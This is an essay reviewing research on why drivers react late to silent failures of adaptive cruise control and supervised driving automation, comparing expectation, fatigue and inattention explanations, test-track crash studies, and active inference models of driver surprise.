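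The expectancy account of visual attention offers another explanation, which the study can't rule out. Both models assume that the driver watches the van throughout, but Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues report no eye-movement data, and drivers who trusted the ACC may have looked away more often. Those who happened to be looking at the van would then have braked early and the others late, which would produce both the delay and the wider spread. The fitted gain can't show whether a driver accumulated evidence slowly or received none for a second.

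The two causes may also work together. With a gain of 4.0 instead of 4.8, a driver who expected the ACC to hold its headway would brake after 4.1 seconds instead of 3.9. A modest loss of alertness would add about 0.2 seconds to the 1.2 seconds that come from expectation. After ten minutes of driving, a modest loss seems more plausible than a two-thirds drop in gain. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that future studies could combine the models.

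### Later tests

No published study seems to have repeated this comparison. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications but left out those about drivers taking over from automation. They found that even in manual driving and other traffic tasks, researchers had not tested most models on data other than those used to fit them.

*Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) is the closest follow-up. In its simulator, 64 drivers followed other vehicles at 65 mph with a one-second headway, using automation that steered and controlled speed. In some drives, the vehicle ahead braked at 2 or 5 m/s², a much wider range than in the earlier study. This range would have suited a test for the interaction that the lower gain model predicts, but every driver was using automation, so there were no manual braking times to compare with.

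The researchers fitted an accumulation model with looming prediction error as its input, and it matched the braking times better than a standard reaction-time distribution did. They did not test a lower gain as an alternative. Their fit also shows why it is risky to infer drivers' psychology from parameter values. The best-fitting value of m was −0.3, which adds 0.3 to the running total every second whatever the driver sees. Ignoring noise, the modelled driver would brake after 3.3 seconds even with no unexpected looming.

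Newer work on silent failures mostly addresses other questions. *From Awareness to Intent (2026)*, for example, examines whether drivers cope better when the interface shows them what the automation perceives and which manoeuvre it is planning. *Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* does relate both fatigue and trust to model parameters, but it relies on drivers' own ratings and manipulates neither.

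### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would vary drivers' expectations and their alertness separately. To vary expectations, for example, some drivers could use an ACC that normally brakes as hard as the van, starting one second after it, while others use one that starts two seconds after it. Once both groups had seen their ACC work equally often, it would fail silently in the same way for both.

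If the van brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the gain is 4.8, the looming prediction model predicts braking times of 3.5 seconds for drivers used to the prompt ACC and 4.2 seconds for those used to the slow one. The lower gain model predicts no difference, as long as the two groups are equally aroused. The predicted difference of 0.7 seconds is more than four times the difference that the original test had to detect. The slow ACC might also keep drivers more alert, because it lets the van get closer, and so make them respond sooner. Since this would shorten the delay that the looming prediction model predicts, a clear delay in this group would be strong evidence for the model.

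The experimenters could vary arousal by changing the length of the drive while keeping the number of braking events the same. Half of each group might experience the failure after 20 minutes and the other half after 90. Both halves would have seen the ACC succeed equally often, so any extra delay after 90 minutes would be hard to attribute to a longer record of success. Each driver should face only one failure, because the first changes what people expect.

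The experimenters would also need to check that arousal had changed, which they could do by recording heart rate and pupil size. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, which also measured pupil size, notes that performance on difficult tasks is best at moderate arousal and gets worse when arousal is too high or too low. A small drop in arousal would therefore not necessarily slow a tense driver down. With eye tracking, the experimenters could separately analyze drivers who were looking at the van when it began to brake.

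A third group could switch from ACC to CC near the end of the long drive, shortly before the van brakes. These drivers would know that the car would no longer slow by itself. If expectation causes the delay, they should brake about as early as people who had used CC all along. If drowsiness from an hour and a half of monitoring causes it, they should still brake late. Changing systems might wake them up, so the pupil and heart-rate recordings would be most important in this group, to check whether they were still drowsy.

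The experimenters could also use a wider range of braking. As braking increases from 2 to 6 m/s², the delay in the illustration falls from 2.07 to 1.19 seconds in the lower gain model, but only from 1.32 to 1.05 seconds in the looming prediction model. The predicted reductions therefore differ by about 0.6 seconds, provided that the ACC can normally brake hard enough for drivers to expect it to hold its headway.

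## Why drivers can watch a hazard and still not react

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues could not tell whether some of their drivers braked late because they were looking elsewhere. In a series of test-track experiments, researchers at Volvo Cars recorded where drivers looked and found that drivers can hit an object while looking straight at it.

### Crashing with eyes on the object

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. These employees included the 76 drivers in the test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues, and the event was the same. After 30 minutes of supervised automation, the lead car swerved aside to reveal a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

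In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One look at the centre of the steering wheel lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the object appeared. In this experiment, the car began braking by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object, and by then only one driver had begun to steer.

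In the other two experiments, the car did not respond to the object, and the researchers tried harder to keep drivers engaged. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to step in. The other 60 had about half an hour of training, which explained that the car might not detect an obstacle in the road and that they would then have to brake or steer. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for too long, and half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

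| Preparation | Hands-on-wheel rule | Object | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The groups are so small that the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but the experiments can't show whether they also prevented crashes. More than a quarter of drivers crashed despite the reminders and instructions. We don't know how many would have crashed without them, because no group drove without reminders in a car that didn't brake for the object. The first group got no reminders, but its car braked by itself.

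### What a model of looking leaves out

N-SEEV counts an event as noticed once the simulated eye lands on it. Nearly all of these drivers had their eyes on the road ahead for the last two seconds, so a model of this kind would count them as having noticed the object. It has no step between noticing an object and deciding to steer around it, and many of these drivers seem to have failed at that step.

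A weak visual signal doesn't explain the crashes either. An object three seconds away already produces looming of 0.33 per second, well above the level of about 0.2 at which many drivers in real crashes and near-crashes began to brake. The object was also avoidable. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same event after half an hour with ACC, which left the steering to the driver.

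Where drivers looked still made some difference. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the complete drives of 54 participants and found three earlier patterns that were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but the sample was small, so it would need testing on new drivers.

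Looking at the road too little and staring at its centre may both be signs that a driver has stopped following what the car is doing. If so, a system that only checks whether the driver is facing forward would miss the drivers who stare.

### The gap between noticing and acting

Pipkorn and colleagues used video of the same 76 drivers to time the steps of their response. They recorded when each driver first showed signs of recognising something unexpected, such as stretching their neck to see better, and when the driver took hold of the wheel and began to steer. Drivers could react early because the object came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the cars passed through a curve and over a crest, before the lead car hid it again.

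After the event, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The 46 high-trust drivers first showed surprise a median of 7.6 seconds before reaching the object, and the 26 low-trust drivers a median of 7.3 seconds before, which was not a significant difference. But the high-trust drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

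Drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier at the inflatable car than at the bag, probably because the car was larger, but they did not steer significantly earlier. This suggests that slow noticing was not the main problem.

Slow noticing may still have contributed to some of the crashes. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who didn't, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The timings are also somewhat subjective, since one person judged from video when each driver looked surprised.

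The drivers' own explanations mostly point to trust. Those who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Many of the drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had thought the car would deal with the object. One said, "I trusted the car". According to a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act.

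But drivers gave these ratings and explanations after the event, and someone who has just failed to steer around a garbage bag may cite trust to explain the failure. A few also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They may have been right, since they knew they were in an experiment and had two test leaders in the car. On a public road, the same amount of trust might lead to fewer crashes.

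### Hands on the wheel

Having to hold the wheel did not make drivers respond sooner. The median trained driver who had to hold it began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver who didn't have to. Nine of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel crashed, as did seven of the 30 who were not. With so few drivers, the requirement's effect on the crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of around 15 percentage points to an increase of nearly 30.

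The result may not apply to other failures. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel might help with a steering fault because the driver can feel it, but the driver can't feel a garbage bag on the road before hitting it.

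### Late responses without misplaced trust

Lee and colleagues' own experiment suggests that misplaced trust isn't the only reason people look at a hazard but still react late. In their simulator, 48 people drove through a town, both manually and with hands-off supervised automation. Pedestrians sometimes stepped into the road, and oncoming cars sometimes turned across the driver's path. Eye tracking showed that drivers first looked at these hazards equally early in both conditions, but they started to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with automation.

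The researchers had told the drivers that the automation couldn't detect or respond to any hazard on the road. Drivers also encountered an event about once a minute, so they had little reason to think that the car would save them. They may have been late because their hands were off the wheel, or because the researchers had asked them to keep the automation on as much as possible. When driving manually, they often slowed down or steered before a pedestrian had stepped out at all, which is easier for someone who is already controlling the car. (The researchers counted any steering movement of more than two degrees as a response, so some of the early responses in manual driving may have been ordinary steering.)

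A driver can therefore know they have to act and still act later than they would when driving manually. This doesn't explain why high-trust and low-trust drivers differed on the test track, since both groups were supervising the same automation.

### Training drivers to expect more or less

Researchers can better test whether expectations cause late responses by changing them beforehand than by asking about them afterwards. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) changed the expectations of 96 drivers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Half were told that the car's steering automation would keep them centred in the lane and might need their help "in rare circumstances". The others were told that it would make only slight corrections and that they would likely need to intervene. The researchers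 also set the automation's ability to high or low, so the training was accurate for some drivers and inaccurate for others.

Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then on a test track at 40 mph. On some stretches of track they texted or watched a video. On the seventh of 12 stretches, something unexpected happened without any alert. For some drivers, the car began to leave its lane. For others, the car directly ahead swerved away to reveal another that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

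Neither the training nor the car's ability had a significant effect on how long the event took to resolve. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Just before the event, drivers with the more optimistic training had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, although the confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 9.4. These drivers did not respond significantly later.

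This is at most weak evidence against expectation as the cause of late responses. The two versions of the training differed only in their information about steering, but drivers who met the slow car were relying on ACC to brake. The training therefore gave them no reason to respond differently to the slow car, yet the main analysis combined that event with the lane departures. Drivers had also spent about 45 minutes with the automated car before these events, and what they had seen it do may have influenced them more than the training did.

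Several of the drivers who met the slow car were looking ahead and paying attention but didn't brake. They said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting was not necessarily a mistake here, because the ACC could slow their car, but drivers who waited in the same way on the Volvo test track crashed. A driver who has seen only cases that the automation can handle has no easy way to learn when waiting is dangerous.

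One failure doesn't necessarily teach drivers this either. The 16 Volvo drivers who read the manual had already experienced a failure halfway through the drive, when the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of them did nothing, and five crashed into the bag 15 minutes later. In Russell and colleagues' study, drivers looked at the road slightly more after the surprise event and were less likely to take their hands off the wheel, but their trust ratings did not change significantly.

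### Why a confident driver should be more surprised

These results are hard to explain with predictive processing, which treats trust as the precision of a prediction and gives errors more weight when the prediction is precise. A driver who is certain that the car will brake should therefore notice soonest when it doesn't, but on the test track the drivers who trusted the car steered later than the others.

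Part of the answer is that being surprised by an observation and changing one's mind because of it are different things. Suppose that a driver has a belief with mean μ and precision P (the prior), and then receives a sensory signal x with precision S. If both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives

new belief = μ + [S / (S + P)] × (x − μ)

The belief moves a fraction S / (S + P) of the way towards the sensory signal, where S is the signal's precision and P is the prior's. The belief moves 50% of the way if the two are equally precise, and 10% if the prior is nine times as precise as the signal.

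For example, a driver expects the car to be braking at 3 m/s² but feels no braking. If the prior and the signal are equally precise, the driver believes the car is braking at 1.5 m/s². If the prior is nine times as precise, the driver believes it is braking at 2.7 m/s², almost as hard as expected.

The more trusting driver, whose prior is more precise, is more surprised by the missing braking but changes their mind less. The variance of what the driver expects to feel is 1/P + 1/S, because both the belief and the senses are uncertain. If the signal has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², this variance is 2 when the prior and the signal are equally precise and 1.11 when the prior is nine times as precise. The earlier formula then gives a surprise of 3.5 in the first case and 5.0 in the second.

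A strong prior delays a change of mind but doesn't prevent it. After n independent signals of the same kind, the fraction becomes nS / (nS + P). A driver's belief therefore moves halfway after one signal if the prior is as precise as that signal, and after nine signals if the prior is nine times as precise.

### Three replies to the difficulty

If the driver expects the automation to brake late, the early looming is what they predicted, so there is no error for a precise prediction to amplify. In the first Volvo experiment, the car braked two seconds before it would have hit the object. A driver who expects this has nothing to react to until then. If they take another second to notice that the car isn't braking and respond, they will steer with one second left, close to the median of 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. But the drivers who had to avoid the object themselves had never seen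 this car brake for an obstacle, so nobody knows when they expected it to. An expectation of late braking also doesn't easily explain why about half of the drivers who crashed never steered, since the error should have been large by the end.

Another reply is that the evidence was ambiguous and a strong prior outweighed it, as in the calculation above. For the last three seconds the object was in plain view in the middle of the drive path, but it was much less clear what the car would do about it. A car that is about to brake looks and feels the same as one that will never brake, so a driver who trusts the car can see the object clearly and still believe the car will deal with it.

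To illustrate the delay, suppose that a driver weighs two possibilities, that the car will act and that it won't, and that the evidence doubles the odds of a failure every 0.2 seconds after the object comes into view. A driver who initially thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the car won't act reaches even odds after 0.6 seconds and has 2.4 seconds left. A driver who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs 2.0 seconds and has 1.0 left.

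Sensible drivers would act before a failure became as likely as not, because a crash is much worse than an unnecessary swerve. If it is 100 times worse, they should act once the chance of failure reaches about 1%, which takes about 0.7 seconds for the driver who started at 1 in 1,000. Drivers on the test track may also have waited so long because hitting an inflatable car would have done them little harm.

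The remaining reply is that trusting drivers look less and so receive fewer signals. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* offers some support, since it suggests that drivers move their gaze to new points on the road more often when they are less certain of the car's path. If uncertainty about the automation's behaviour has the same effect, drivers who are more certain of it should check it less. Pipkorn and colleagues report that about 70% of the drivers who crashed showed low attention to the road during the half-hour before the event. However, reduced looking can't explain why drivers failed to act in the final seconds, when almost all of them had their eyes on the road.

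Researchers could test these replies separately. The comparison of prompt and slow ACC proposed earlier would show whether predicted looming causes the delay. If ambiguity causes it, a display showing that the car hasn't detected the object should remove most of the delay, even though the driver's view of the road is unchanged. If reduced looking causes it, the delay should disappear when the comparison includes only drivers who were looking at the object. Given the Volvo results, reduced looking is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

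### When surprise captures attention

*Stochastic surprisal* summarises work by Becker, Horstmann and others on the expectancy-mismatch hypothesis, which holds that attention suppresses what people expect and focuses on what they don't. An unexpected stimulus captures attention, and the brain then checks whether it conflicts with what the person expected. For example, someone who has been looking through rows of grey letters might look straight at a red one.

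This supports the idea that a confident driver should notice a failure quickly, but noticing something unexpected doesn't always speed up the right response. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found that drivers in a virtual simulation braked more slowly but kept their lane more precisely when their expectations about distractors were wrong.

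People can also miss unexpected things that are in full view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes the best-known experiments. Neisser and Becklen asked people to count basketball passes in a video that also showed a woman walking past with an umbrella, and 79% missed her. In a later version by Simons and Chabris, 46% missed a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume. A gorilla at a basketball game should be extremely surprising according to the mathematics above.

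The same thing happens in less artificial tasks, with objects that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. General ability doesn't seem to protect people much. In *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015) found a link between working memory and noticing in only one of their tasks, and it was fairly weak.

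### What separates capture from blindness

People are more likely to miss something in plain view when another task already occupies their attention. Those who miss the gorilla are busy counting passes. In predictive processing accounts, attention increases the precision of some sensory signals at the expense of others, so even a very large error may have little effect if it comes from a signal the person is ignoring. A driver who glances up from texting is in a similar position, but most of the Volvo drivers had no other task when the object appeared.

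People are also more likely to notice something unexpected if it resembles what they are looking for. Radiologists searching for something light on a scan, for example, are probably more likely to notice an unexpected light object than a dark one. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness* tested 171 people monitoring security footage. Of these, 79% missed an unexpected event when it was unrelated to their task, and 55% still missed it when it was relevant. The experienced operators among them had no clear advantage.

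Whether someone notices an unexpected event may also depend on how specific their prediction is. Someone who has seen only grey letters has learned to expect grey, and a red letter directly contradicts this. Someone counting passes has probably made no prediction about gorillas. A driver who has watched ACC brake hundreds of times has a specific prediction about how the gap will change, so surprise should help them notice when it changes differently. A driver who has never thought about how the car would respond to a garbage bag may have only a vague sense that it can cope.

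Both outcomes may have occurred on the Volvo test track. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't perceived the object when it first came into view, although video showed them looking at the road towards it. This looks like inattentional blindness, but Victor and colleagues do not report how many of the drivers who avoided the object said the same. Such reports are also not entirely reliable. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who deny having noticed an object can still judge its features better than chance, so they may have been slightly aware of it.

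When the lead car moved aside, the object became much easier to notice. It was directly ahead and highly relevant to driving, and the lead car's swerve drew attention to it. Most of the drivers who crashed had seen it by then, and many of them reported realising too late that it was up to them to act. At this stage, they probably failed to react because they believed they did not need to, rather than because they had not seen the object.

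A silent ACC failure is harder to notice in one respect, because nothing new appears. The driver sees the same van as before, and the only difference from the prediction is that the car hasn't slowed down. *Now or never* concludes that people tend to notice unexpected objects early or not at all. Drivers have a better chance of noticing the failure late, because the van's image keeps growing, but by then they have less time to brake.

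## Active inference models and whether the theory can be refuted

Predictive processing can explain the same late response in several ways. The driver may have predicted the looming, strongly believed that the car would act, or stopped looking. To test these explanations, researchers need a version of the theory that makes numerical predictions, and active inference models provide one. Each model is a computer simulation of a driver, and researchers call this simulated driver the agent.

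The agent can't directly observe hidden states, such as whether the ACC is working or whether the van ahead is about to brake. It assigns a probability to each possible state and updates the probabilities with every observation. It then considers several plans, predicts what it would observe under each, and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

### How the agent scores a plan

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, calculate expected free energy by adding up two quantities over the time steps that the plan covers:

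expected free energy = −(total pragmatic value + total epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the plan satisfies the agent's preferences:

pragmatic value = average of ln p(o)

Here o is an observation, and the average is over everything the agent thinks it might observe. Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, so p(o) is high for observations the driver wants, such as being in the middle of the lane. For a crash, p(o) is tiny and its logarithm is a large negative number.

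Epistemic value measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states:

epistemic value = H(o) − average of H(o | s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and s is the hidden state. The first term is high if the agent might observe many different things. The second is high if knowing the hidden state would leave the agent just as unsure what it would observe. In thick fog, for example, a driver might see many vague shapes, but they would look vague whatever was ahead, so looking harder reveals little.

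*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) used this approach to model routine driving. Its agent can slow down or move sideways to see past an obstruction that might be hiding a pedestrian. According to Schumann and colleagues, the model also covers drivers who divide their visual attention between the road and something else.

### What a glance is worth

Suppose a driver with ACC can look up at the road or keep reading a message for another second. Reading is slightly more enjoyable, so looking up has 0.05 less pragmatic value (an invented figure). The table shows the epistemic value of looking up, in the same units. A clear glance always reveals whether the ACC has failed, while an ambiguous one gives the right answer 80% of the time.

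| Driver's estimate of the chance that ACC has failed | Value of a clear glance | Value of an ambiguous glance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.325 | 0.073 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

If the agent puts the chance of an ACC failure at 1 in 10, a glance is worthwhile even when the information it gives is ambiguous. At 1 in 100, a glance is only just worthwhile, and only if the information is clear. At 1 in 1,000, the agent keeps reading because it is too confident in the ACC to have a reason to check it.

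However, this example leaves out the main practical reason for looking up, which is that the driver could brake if the ACC had failed. The model by Schumann and colleagues leaves it out too, as do most active inference models. Their agents compare fixed sequences of actions without taking into account that they could act differently depending on what they see. The value these models assign to a glance therefore includes the information it provides but not the benefit of any crash it might prevent.

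Some models do plan ahead in this way, using a method called sophisticated inference. In the model by Schumann and colleagues, a collision at 10 metres per second has a pragmatic value of −10,000. If a glance would prevent such a collision whenever the ACC had failed, its expected value at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 10, or 200 times the penalty for glancing. An agent that planned ahead would therefore keep checking, even with the same beliefs and preferences. So whether active inference predicts that confident drivers stop looking depends on how far ahead the modeller lets the agent plan.

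### Models of automation failures and takeovers

In *Modeling Driver Responses to Automation Failures With Active Inference*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2022) fitted an active inference model to drivers' braking. Of the models discussed here, this model is the most directly relevant to silent failures. Schumann and colleagues group it with models that reproduce only some aspects of behaviour, in this case response times. It isn't designed to explain, for example, why a driver swerves instead of braking.

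The study shares two authors and a funder with the platooning experiment by McDonald and colleagues, and may have used its data. That experiment gives some idea of how much a good fit can prove. Its accumulation model fit better than the standard reaction-time curve, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.06 compared with 0.15, where zero means that two distributions are identical.

But the researchers had tried many combinations of three parameters and kept the one that best matched those same braking times. They did not use the model to predict new ones. The best gain, 7.7, was also near the top of the range they searched (0 to 8), so a wider search might have found a different best value.

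*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* went further by examining what the fitted parameters mean. The researchers fitted a model to takeovers in a driving simulator, and it reproduced the takeover times accurately. They then looked for relationships between the parameters and the drivers' ratings of their own trust, fatigue and situation awareness. Their method assumed that most of these relationships were zero unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

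More fatigued drivers were less certain about whether they needed to take over, apparently because they could infer less from what they observed about the state they were in. Drivers with better situation awareness had a more precise understanding of the environment and how it changes. For drivers who reported more trust, each state covered a wider range of conditions. This may mean that trusting drivers accept more looming as normal.

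This could delay a response considerably. Suppose that looming averages 0.05 per second when the ACC is working and 0.15 when it has failed, and that it varies around both averages with a standard deviation of σ. Each time the driver observes looming of 0.15, the logarithm of the odds of a failure rises by

(0.15 − 0.05)² / (2σ²)

A driver who initially puts the chance of an automation failure at 1 in 1,000 needs four observations to reach even odds if σ is 0.05, because each observation adds 2 to the log-odds of failure. If σ is 0.10, each adds only 0.5, and the driver needs 14.

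The finding about trust fits poorly with Engström and colleagues' definition of trust as the precision of the driver's predictions about the automation, because more trust went with more variance, and so with less precision. The finding and the definition can be reconciled, because the definition concerns what the driver expects the automation to do, while the variance concerns how closely the driver associates what they see with a particular state. By Bayes' rule, a strong prior and a vague signal both slow a change of mind. Still, linking trust to high precision in one paper and low precision in another is confusing.

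The results don't clearly separate expectation from fatigue either, since both seem to weaken the link between what drivers see and what they conclude. In the related study *Is trust a belief, observation, or state*, the parameters related to trust were also related to age, so age could explain part of the apparent effect of trust.

### A model of collision avoidance in manual driving

The other main models concern manual driving. Safe-D's *Enhancing automated vehicle safety through testing with realistic driver models*, a project summary from a US university research centre, describes an agent that learned from recordings of real driving how to follow other cars. It predicted drivers' control of the car significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model, a well-known set of car-following rules. It was about as accurate as neural networks in three of four evaluations.

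Schumann and colleagues (final version in *Nature Communications*, 2026) modelled emergencies instead. Their agent does all the driving itself, so the model does not directly cover automation failures, but it shows in detail how expectations could delay a response.

Every 0.2 seconds, the agent observes the other vehicle's visual angle and looming, though it can't perceive looming below a small threshold. It then predicts 75 ways the next six seconds might unfold, favouring those in which the other driver follows the rules of the road. This bias weakens if the other driver has already broken a rule.

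The agent normally keeps its current plan and extends it by one step. Meanwhile, it accumulates surprise, which Schumann and colleagues define as the gap between the best possible pragmatic value and that of the current plan:

new total = old total + λ × surprise

When the accumulated surprise reaches 1, the agent makes a completely new plan. The constant λ sets how fast surprise accumulates, much like the gain in the braking models.

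Suppose that the current plan leads to a collision at 10 metres per second halfway through the next six seconds. If this happens in all 75 predicted futures, and each time step after the collision has a value of −10,000, the total reaches 1 after 1.2 seconds. If it happens in only a third of them, the total takes 3.6 seconds to get there. (This ignores the agent's other preferences and assumes that its predictions stay the same.)

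A driver's trust in ACC could work similarly. As long as the driver predicts that the ACC will brake in most possible futures, few of those futures contain a collision, and surprise builds up slowly. Schumann and colleagues did not test this, but someone could by adding ACC to the model.

The model also breaks a response time into parts. In one simulation, the agent was driving at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle, when that vehicle braked hard. The agent's total response time of 1.4 seconds consisted of 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake.

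### How well the model predicted drivers

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 parameters by hand to make their agent match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency. In the first, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly. The agent's response times in 896 simulations closely followed the trend in a meta-analysis of human braking.

In the second, an oncoming vehicle entered the driver's lane. The comparison data came from a simulator study by Johnson and colleagues, in which 21 or 22 people faced each of three angles of approach. At the middle angle, the vehicle headed straight for the driver and left no clear way out. Most people crashed, and the agent crashed in 82% of simulations. When the researchers let the agent consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at this angle fell to 52%. Limited time to plan could therefore be one reason people crash.

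The agent got the timing of steering partly wrong. People steered sooner when the oncoming vehicle entered their lane at a shallow angle, but the agent did not, and it typically steered at least half a second later than they did. Its response times also varied less than people's, probably because every simulation used the same parameters.

For the third test, Schumann and colleagues kept those parameters and simulated an emergency they had not used to set them. A car at an intersection turned right into the driver's lane without giving way, either from a standstill or without slowing down. The human data came from 52 people in a Canadian simulator study. People usually avoided the car that started from a standstill but often hit the one that didn't slow down, and the agent did the same. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human medians.

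This is much better evidence than another good fit to old data. The prediction wasn't completely independent, because the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each scenario, including the rule that the turning car should give way. But it is reasonable to assume that human drivers know this rule, and the researchers did not choose it to produce a particular response time.

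The researchers also removed parts of the model one at a time. When they removed the expectation that others follow the rules, the agent responded sooner at the intersection and avoided nearly every collision, unlike the human drivers. This supports the idea that a reasonable expectation can delay a response in someone who is watching the road.

Removing epistemic value, by contrast, made no significant difference except to response times when the vehicle ahead braked. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the model is conceptually similar to a standard engineering method that predicts outcomes under uncertainty and chooses the best plan. They keep it because it matters when the agent can find out more, for example by moving to get a better view, although there was little more to find out in these emergencies.

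### Adding emotion

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* extends the same model. It is relevant to automation failures mainly because it includes arousal, which it calculates from the agent's uncertainty about whether there will be a collision. Arousal stayed negligible when another car gave way at an intersection as expected, because the agent had effectively ruled out a collision, but rose when the other car kept going.

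If people work this way, a driver who fully trusts ACC should be calm even on a short drive. Expectation would then cause low arousal, so the two would not be completely separate explanations. But the paper simulates only manual driving, and the agent's arousal is a by-product of its predictions and doesn't affect how quickly it responds. The model therefore can't show whether calm drivers brake later. Its definition of arousal also doesn't obviously cover drowsiness after a long drive, which the fatigue explanation is about.

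### Different measures of surprise

The standard measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, has a drawback in traffic. Suppose that another car could do ten different things and all are equally likely. Whatever it does has a surprise of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), although nothing unusual has happened. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engstrom therefore proposed a measure called residual information:

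residual information = ln p(most likely outcome) − ln p(actual outcome)

In the example with ten equally likely outcomes, this is zero. For a prediction that follows a bell curve, it is the squared error divided by twice the variance, the first term of the earlier formula for surprise.

Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is how much an observation changes a person's beliefs, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs before and after the observation.

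The choice matters a great deal for automation failures. For the earlier driver who expects braking of 3 m/s² but feels none, the measures give these values when the prior is as precise as the sensory signal (moderate trust) or nine times as precise (strong trust):

| Measure | Moderate trust | Strong trust |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability | 3.52 | 5.02 |
| Residual information | 2.25 | 4.05 |
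| Bayesian surprise | 1.22 | 0.41 |

By the first two measures, the more trusting driver is more surprised. By the third, they are less surprised, because they barely change their mind. If drivers respond when surprise reaches a certain level, trust should speed up the response under the first two measures and slow it down under the third. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data could explain either result.

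None of these measures reflects whether the surprise matters. A van that suddenly speeds away may be as unexpected as one that suddenly brakes, but the driver behind the van that speeds away doesn't have to do anything. Schumann and colleagues apply residual information to the agent's preferences, so only outcomes the agent dislikes add to its surprise.

Engström and colleagues also use surprise to decide when to start timing a driver's response. Their NIEON model, whose name refers to a non-impaired driver with their eyes on the conflict, measures response time from the moment events first depart from what the driver expected. Researchers use such response-time models as benchmarks for automated vehicles.

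This can change whether a driver counts as late. In the earlier example, a driver who expected no looming braked after 3.5 seconds, and one used to an ACC that reacts after one second braked after 4.2 seconds. But nothing unexpected happened to the second driver until one second had passed. Measured from that point, the second driver responded in 3.2 seconds, slightly faster than the first.

I think this is a fairer way to judge the driver, although the extra 0.7 seconds is just as dangerous. It also requires researchers to know what the driver expected. If they infer the expectation from the driver's response, they can make almost any driver look normal by changing when they start timing the response. Because NIEON describes an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, it can't show how much of a delay came from drowsiness or looking away.

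### The objection that the theory can fit anything

Critics worry that researchers can make the theory fit any response time by choosing suitable priors and precisions. The looming example shows that this is a real problem. A driver who initially assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, with a σ of 0.05, needs four observations to reach even odds. So does a driver who starts at 1 in 8 with a σ of 0.10. The first driver is much more confident in the ACC and interprets looming more precisely, but we can't tell the two apart by their response times. We could also have found values that required ten observations.

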